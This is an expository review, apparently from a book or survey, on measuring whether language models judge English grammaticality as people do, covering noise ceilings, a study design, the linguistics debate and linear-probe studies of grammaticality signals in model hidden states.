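No model can be expected to reach a correlation of 1 with people's average ratings, because those averages contain noise and would differ somewhat with another group of participants. The human ceiling estimates the highest correlation a model could reach.

Here is a calculation with invented numbers. Twenty people rate every sentence, and the researcher splits them at random into two groups of ten. The two sets of averages have a correlation of 0.80. This is too low for the full group, because an average of 20 ratings is less noisy than an average of ten. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

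reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.60 / 1.80 = 0.89

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability:

ceiling = √0.89 = 0.94

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because the reliability is the expected correlation between two equally noisy sets of averages. A perfect model has no noise of its own, so only the noise in people's averages lowers its correlation. If the ceiling is 0.94, a model with a correlation of 0.75 reaches about 80% of it (0.75 / 0.94).

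In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often mistake the reliability for the maximum correlation. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) appears to make this mistake. In the example, it would lower the ceiling to 0.89 and make the model seem closer to it, at 84%. Using the uncorrected 0.80 as the ceiling would raise the figure to 94%.

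For 1,450 of the journal sentences, the judgments of two halves of the human group had a correlation of 0.86. That gives a reliability of 0.92 for the whole group and a ceiling of 0.96 on a model's correlation with its judgments. ChatGPT's correlation of 0.72 came from the full set of 2,355 sentences. If the ceiling for the full set is similar, ChatGPT reached about three quarters of the maximum correlation.

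The ceiling also differs between constructions. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) split its participants ten times and averaged the results, so the estimate depends less on any one split. Reliability was 0.93 on average but only 0.71 for one class of verbs, which corresponds to ceilings of 0.96 and 0.84. A lower correlation for that class would not by itself show that a model had more trouble with it.

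If the model's scores are noisy too, the maximum correlation is lower. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the two reliabilities and taking the square root. With reliabilities of 0.89 for people and 0.95 for a model, the maximum falls from 0.94 to 0.92.

A typical person will usually score well below the ceiling. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), fluency scores averaged over 80 raters were reliable enough to give a ceiling of 0.99, but a single rater's correlation with the average was only 0.62. Lau and colleagues (2020) also reported separate figures for one person and for half the group. A model that beats a typical person may still be far from the ceiling, so a study should report both the single-person score and the ceiling.

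### A complete design

Suppose a team wants to know whether four current chat models judge ten English constructions the way native speakers do. The numbers below are a starting point that the team could adjust after a pilot study.

The team writes 24 new minimal pairs for each construction, for a total of 240 pairs (480 sentences). Each pair uses different words from the others, and the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences have the same average length. Two linguists label the sentences independently. If they disagree about a pair, the team still uses it to measure how closely the models' judgments resemble people's, but leaves it out of the accuracy score. The sentences stay offline until testing ends, to keep them out of the models' training data.

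People and models do the same two tasks. They give yes/no judgments of single sentences and make forced choices between the two sentences in a pair. Each person does the yes/no task first, because seeing the pairs would reveal what is being tested. No one sees material from the same pair twice.

| | People | Each model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | 300 people, in ten groups of 30 | Eight prompt wordings |
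| Yes/no task | 48 sentences per person | All 480 sentences, three runs per wording |
| Forced choice | 24 pairs per person | All 240 pairs in both orders, three runs per wording and order |
| Answers collected | 30 per sentence, 30 per pair | 24 per sentence, 48 per pair |

The human sample is large by earlier standards. In Langsford and colleagues' 2018 study, reliability levelled off at about 13 judgments per item. With small samples, forced choice sometimes showed a significant preference for one sentence, then for the other as more data were added. The team should recruit about 350 people, since some will fail the attention checks. Morosi and colleagues excluded 51 of 364 participants (14%).

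Kishore recommends six to ten prompt wordings because estimates from three or four are very imprecise. In a design with eight, one should be the exact instructions people receive, and two experts should confirm that the others ask for the same judgment. Each model answer should come from a fresh session. As a secondary check, the models should also work through some complete lists, each in a single session, as people do.

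Four models are too few to support conclusions about language models in general. Lin suggests about 20 for estimating how much models vary, and treats results from fewer than five as describing only those models. The team therefore reports a separate result for each model.

**Preregistration.** Before collecting the main data, the team records the sentences, labels, prompts, model versions, settings, exclusion rules and analysis. It develops the prompts on separate pilot sentences so that it can't choose the wording that gives the most attractive result. It also specifies in advance one main test for each of the four models and a correction for multiple tests, such as the Holm method, and treats all other comparisons as exploratory. Finally, it decides in advance how to score replies that are neither "yes" nor "no" and when to stop collecting data.

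In the main analysis, the team takes each of the 240 pairs and subtracts the share of people who chose the labelled sentence from the share of the model's answers that did, then averages the differences. People and models judge the same pairs, so a difficult pair affects both. To get a confidence interval, the team repeatedly draws new samples of pairs and people from the data and recalculates the average.

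If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across pairs, the standard error of the average over 240 pairs is about 25 / √240, or 1.6 points. The 90% interval is then about ±2.7 points, narrow enough to test for equivalence within 5 points. For a single construction with 24 pairs, the interval would be almost ±9 points, so the team reports those results as estimates and does not claim equivalence. These figures do not include variation between people, so the team should simulate the whole study with pilot data before fixing the sample size.

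Equivalence on this test would show only that people and the model choose the labelled sentence about equally often. The team therefore also calculates the following:

- accuracy against the labels, with d′ and the criterion for the yes/no task, to separate ability from bias;
- the average gap between people's and the model's acceptance rates, sentence by sentence;
- the correlation with people's acceptance rates, next to the human ceiling and a typical person's correlation, for each construction as well as overall;
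- a mixed-effects model with random effects for people, prompts and pairs, to check that the main result does not depend on the method.

Researchers can also check whether the gap between model and human judgments grows with sentence length or word rarity. In Kishore's simulation, the models favored longer answers more than the human raters did, and none of the usual measures of reliability or agreement revealed this difference.

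Each person sees only about five single sentences per construction, too few to show which dialect group that person belongs to. Where the team expects speakers to differ, as with singular *themselves*, it recruits another 40 people to judge 24 sentences of that construction, one from each pair. It can then check whether a model's answers resemble those of one group or fall between those of the two groups.

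A paper comparing models with people should report the results for every prompt, including the worst, and the number of excluded people and unusable replies. It should also give the exact model versions, settings and dates of testing, because companies can change a model without changing its name. The sentences, individual human answers and complete model replies should be published so that others can rescore them. Anyone repeating the study with a later model should write new sentences, because that model may have been trained on the published ones.

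## Would agreement show that a model knows grammar as speakers do?

If such a study found that a chat model's judgments match people's within the chosen margin, many readers would conclude that the model knows English grammar. Linguists similarly infer what people know about grammar from their judgments. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that the same inference works for a neural network if the data are good enough. Other linguists object that a model could give the same answers without knowing any grammar, or with knowledge quite unlike a speaker's.

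### From matching answers to shared knowledge

In 2024, Leivada, Günther and Dentella argued that human-like answers on one task don't prove that a model has human-like knowledge. A model with that knowledge would give human-like answers, but a model without it might too. They compared this to a clock, which can show the right time even when it is broken. They want evidence from many tasks, and evidence about how a model reaches its answers. They apply the same caution to failure, and say that their 2023 study showed only that three models did badly at one kind of judgment.

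The logic is correct, but a match can still be good evidence. A stopped clock shows the right minute twice a day, so it would be right in about one of every 720 random checks. A clock that is right in ten random checks has almost certainly not stopped. Likewise, a model's agreement with people is stronger evidence that it knows the grammar when it would be hard to agree without that knowledge.

A model can sometimes match speakers' judgments quite easily with a shallow rule. Futrell and Mahowald cite a test in which a program that only counted short word sequences did fairly well on parts of BLiMP. A better test uses sentences on which a shallow rule and the real grammatical rule give different answers. They describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. This text fits both the rule that a verb agrees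 with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. The rules conflict in *The key to the cabinets is on the table*, where the models preferred *is*, which agrees with the subject. They could not have copied this from their training text, which contained no such sentences.

Even agreement on many well-chosen tests would not settle whether a model knows grammar as speakers do. The model could follow the rules of English without storing or applying them as speakers do, just as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch can show the same time although they work differently.

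Leivada and colleagues add that a model that outscores people is not behaving like a person, which is true by definition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the linguists' preferred sentence more often than people did. This is evidence that it had learned the contrasts linguists describe, but also that it differs from ordinary speakers.

### Likely or grammatical?

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that models confuse what is likely with what is grammatical. He gave ChatGPT the beginning of a sentence, *The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday*, and asked whether *are* or *destroys* was the better next word. ChatGPT chose *are*, which agrees with *horses* instead of the subject, *duck*. *Destroys* is strange but grammatical. Katzir concluded that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to such models. Wang and colleagues dispute this conclusion.

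One answer from a 2023 chat model is weak evidence, especially since the question asked for the "better" word and did not mention grammar. But the general worry doesn't depend on this example, because models sometimes give an ungrammatical string a higher probability than a grammatical one. Hu and colleagues showed that this can happen even if a model has learned the grammar, but their derivation does not show that any model represents grammaticality separately from probability.

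Katzir also discussed sentences like *The woman that Sue phoned and that Tom will ask Ann about left*, which is grammatical. Adding *his plan* after *about* makes it ungrammatical, because the first clause then has a gap (after *phoned*) and the second does not. Given a similar pair, ChatGPT chose the ungrammatical version. Katzir held that every English-speaking child grasps this rule, and that his argument would stand even if a later model succeeded after training on more text. For him, the relevant comparison is between what a model and a child learn from similar amounts of language. Results from large commercial models have little bearing on that comparison, because those models were trained on far more language than any child could hear.

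### Models as something to study

Bolhuis and colleagues go further in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), calling the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that what a system learns from does not limit what it can represent. Children, for instance, learn from a stream of sound without being given sentence diagrams. A grammar can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, builds phrases inside other phrases and assigns a probability to each way of building one.

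This reply defeats the argument that models cannot learn sentence structure, but only experiments can show whether they have learned it. Futrell and Mahowald believe the experiments show that models have learned real hierarchical structure, though they concede that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people seem to.

They see language models as model systems, not as people or replacements for linguistic theory. Researchers can take these systems apart in ways they cannot take apart a person. A thought experiment about c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree that many grammatical rules refer to, shows what linguists might gain. If researchers found one artificial neuron that was positive exactly when one word c-commanded another, they could conclude that the relation is useful for handling English and that a learner can acquire it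 with little built-in knowledge of language. They would also have a hypothesis about how a brain might represent it.

Futrell and Mahowald stress that no real experiment gives such a clean result. Failing to find the neuron would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers might have used the wrong method, models might not use c-command, or people might not use it either.

They also make the more ambitious claim that models and brains may work alike. They argue that a hard problem with many constraints probably has few solutions, so different systems that solve it should end up with similar ones. For example, networks trained to recognise objects develop edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Resnik, one of their critics, asks them to imagine aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect the aliens' brains to work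 like ours.

Resnik also points out that systems can solve the same problem in different ways, as when sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by using echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists could still learn a great deal from sharks about catching prey. That is a good argument for studying models, but it does not support the idea that models and people share a mechanism, since sharks and dolphins do not share one.

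### What a linear probe is

Researchers can test Katzir's charge about likelihood by looking for a signal of grammaticality, separate from likelihood, in a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes after each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the researchers count the sentence as grammatical. They fit the weights on one set of labelled sentences and test the probe on others.

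Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a particularly simple kind of probe, the mass-mean probe. They subtracted the average hidden state of the bad sentences from that of the good ones and used the difference as the probe's weights. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 1) for good sentences and (−2, −1) for bad ones. The weights would be (4, 2). A new sentence with the state (1, −1) would score 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, which is positive, so it would count as grammatical.

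The mass-mean probe is deliberately simple, so that it can only pick up a difference already present in the language model's internal representations. A more powerful classifier might learn some grammar from the labelled sentences, and its success would then be weak evidence about the language model.

### Twenty-five models and 67 tests

Li and Kim tested 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They fitted each probe on 1,600 sentences from a collection of linguists' examples, which includes the *Linguistic Inquiry* sample of 2013 and sentences from a syntax textbook. The probe's input was the hidden state at the final punctuation mark, after the model had processed the whole sentence. They tested the probe on BLiMP's 67 datasets of 2,000 sentences each.

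A probe succeeded on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate, by at least five percentage points, than probes fitted with shuffled labels. Probes for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%), while those for the largest, Qwen3-14B, succeeded on 63 (94.0%). Probes for every other model succeeded on at least 27.

These percentages count datasets, so they are a poor guide to how many sentences a probe got right. Guessing gives 50%, and an accuracy of about 55% could be enough to count as success on a dataset. In a later experiment with five of the strongest models, the probes' accuracy in English averaged 66.6%. This kind of probe can therefore detect the signal in many constructions, but rather inaccurately.

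Li and Kim also used the probe to choose between the two sentences in each minimal pair, so it can be compared directly with string probability. The probe was as much as 13.4 points less accurate than probability for small models, but for large ones it was sometimes more accurate, by up to 6.9 points. On some datasets the probe did better in nearly every model, while on others probability did better. A researcher who used only one method would miss some of what a model has learned.

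### Is the probe detecting something else?

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, so the probe might have been detecting probability. To check, Li and Kim fitted new probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20%. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and should have failed on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and it rose in some. Only the smallest models lost many of their earlier successes.

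This is strong evidence that the probe does not simply detect the probability of the whole sentence. The probe could still be detecting a single unexpected word, because even a highly probable sentence can contain one word that does not fit.

Li and Kim ran a test that helps with that problem. They fitted probes on plausible sentences, then tested them on sentences whose verbs did not suit their subjects or objects, like *The idea ate the lamp*. Both the grammatical and the ungrammatical test sentences had this fault, so a probe that detected general oddity should have struggled to tell them apart. Average accuracy fell by only about one point, and 90% of the successful probes still succeeded.

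Grammar was not completely separate from meaning. Probes fitted on grammar succeeded on 11.2% of tests that involved other properties, such as whether a sentence was true, easy to imagine or about a possible event. Probes fitted on those properties succeeded on 11.5% of the grammar tests. By comparison, probes fitted on one grammatical contrast succeeded on 55.9% of the tests of a different contrast.

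To find out whether this overlap explained the main result, Li and Kim removed it. In the two-number example, if only the second number encodes plausibility, removing that direction changes the weights from (4, 2) to (4, 0), and the researcher can check whether the new weights still work. The real probes worked about as well after the removal, except in smaller models. Removing the average direction of other grammar probes instead reduced their accuracy to chance. Li and Kim conclude that the original probe captures both grammaticality and general acceptability, but mostly grammaticality.

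### Does one signal cover different errors and languages?

A model might have one signal for agreement errors and an unrelated one for misplaced *ever*. To test this, Li and Kim fitted a probe on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tried it on all the others. The share of successes fell by only about two points when they counted only tests on a different phenomenon. Probes were on average 6.6 points more accurate on their own phenomenon. Similar lengths and shared words explained some of the differences in accuracy, but not the successes. The largest models therefore seem to have a signal that covers many kinds of error, along with information specific to each.

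The 40 datasets also mark the word at which an error becomes certain, such as *likes* in *These dogs likes to jump*. Probes detected the error from that word onwards, but not at the word before it, where both versions of the sentence are still grammatical. This makes it less likely that an accidental difference between the two sets of sentences produced the result.

Transfer between languages was less consistent. Li and Kim fitted probes on English in five strong models and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. In the Llama models, these probes succeeded almost as often as probes fitted on the tested language itself, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they succeeded much less often. Some models may therefore have a signal that several languages share, but not every capable model develops one.

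### Probes fitted on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their classifier, which they trained on published sentences and damaged copies of them. For example, *What is his usual food, Nelly?* became *What his , Nelly?* A language model classified about 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical.

| | Li and Kim | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
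| Base models | 25, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters | 6, with 1 to 9 billion parameters |
| Source of bad sentences | Linguists' examples | Random damage to published text |
| Probe | Difference between two averages | Weights adjusted to fit the labels |
| Layer | Always the last | The best one, usually near the middle |
| Compared with string probability in minimal pairs | Worse in small models, sometimes better in large ones | Better in English |

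The two designs have different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' probe was fitted on damaged text, which is much cruder than a linguist's examples, so it might have detected only garbled sentences, but it also worked on the subtle contrasts in BLiMP. Li and Kim fitted their probes on subtle contrasts. Those probes were generally less accurate, which Li and Kim attribute to their simpler method and to using the last layer of every model. Because the two studies used such different bad sentences, the same accidental feature of those sentences is unlikely to explain both results.

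The scores from Wang and colleagues' probe correlated only 0.09 to 0.47 with string probability, depending on the model and benchmark, and adding probability to the probe brought no consistent improvement. A second probe could recover more than half of the variation in probability from the hidden states. A model can therefore hold information about both grammaticality and probability, and its information about grammaticality is not just information about probability in another form.

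The English probe also beat string probability on most tests in six other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, it picked the better Chinese sentence in 75% of pairs, compared with 62% for probability. Dutch was an exception, where probability scored 86% and the probe 84%. Probes fitted on other languages transferred less well, perhaps because the models' training data contained much more English.

Together, the two studies are evidence against Katzir's claim that language models have no distinction between likely and grammatical. Base models with a billion or more parameters contain information about grammaticality that their string probabilities do not fully reflect. Li and Kim consider it settled that models can represent the distinction. That seems fair for the larger models and most of the English contrasts they tested, although some contrasts remained undetectable.

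How the signal arises is less clear. Li and Kim note that the models' training text may have included lessons for language learners and linguistics papers, including the one that introduced BLiMP. Another possibility is that errors tend to occur near other errors, so one error helps a model predict the next. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, ungrammatical sentences of one type made models more tolerant of errors of another type, which fits this idea. Nobody has yet checked whether errors cluster in the training text.

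### Does the signal affect what models do?

Information can be present in a model without affecting its output. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, tested this for two kinds of information. The first was verb bias, the tendency of some verbs to occur more often in one sentence structure than in another. When the researchers edited the direction that represented this bias in the models' internal vectors, the models' preferences between structures shifted as expected. The same vectors also contained signals about prediction errors, which could in principle have helped the models adapt to their prompts, but the models did not use these signals when producing sentences.

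The direction a probe finds may also be the wrong one to edit. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how a Llama chat model handles conflicting instructions, such as requests for both plain text and a structured data format. A direction calculated from the difference between two averages, as in Li and Kim's method, separated the cases best. But adding it to the hidden states scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of behavior and made the model refuse or repeat itself. An average of four other probes scored 0.530. So even if editing Li and Kim's direction did not affect a model's judgments, editing a related direction might.

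The causal evidence is better for particular constructions. Futrell and Mahowald cite several studies in which researchers altered parts of a network and changed how it handled grammatical agreement. Neither of the two probe studies did this for the general grammaticality signal. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* used a suitable method on statements about whole categories, like *Ducks lay eggs*. The researchers shifted a model's hidden state along a chosen direction while the model processed a question about acceptability, and measured how much its rating changed. They warn that close to the point where the model answers, a direction may partly encode the number the model is about to give. An experiment on grammaticality would have to deal with the same problem.

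A chat model's stated judgments are even less direct evidence of its grammatical knowledge, because a model can contain the information and report it badly. The probe studies used base models that processed sentences without answering questions about them. Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), writes that surprisal reveals grammatical knowledge in base models that "appear incapable" of explicit judgments. "Incapable" is too strong for the larger base models, since the base version of Llama-3 chose the better sentence in 77% of BLiMP pairs when asked.

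For the same reason, wrong answers to difficult questions are weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Murphy and colleagues told o3-mini-high to pretend that *glart* meant both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. They then asked whether *Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts* was grammatical, and the model wrongly accepted the extra last word. Futrell and Mahowald reply that professional linguists would hesitate over the question, and that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer in 2026. The string they print has five words instead of six, so they may not have repeated the test exactly. They also suggest that a model may use an entirely different system for explicit questions about grammar than for ordinary writing.

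### Do people have a similar signal?

Neither probe study collected data from people. Both used existing labels, which record whether a sentence is good or bad but not how bad it sounds. A probe could separate good sentences from bad ones perfectly and still rank the bad ones very differently from how speakers would.

Some evidence suggests a broader similarity between models and brains. Futrell and Mahowald cite studies in which language models' hidden states predict activity in the brain's language areas, though they say the picture is less clear than in vision. Such predictions could depend on word meaning, sentence length or how expected each word is, so they do not show that the brain computes anything like the direction Li and Kim found.

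Li and Kim also point out that a study of how such signals develop would apply to people only if the models were trained on carefully chosen text with little or no explicit discussion of grammar. Wang and colleagues strongly advise against drawing any conclusions about human language processing from their results.
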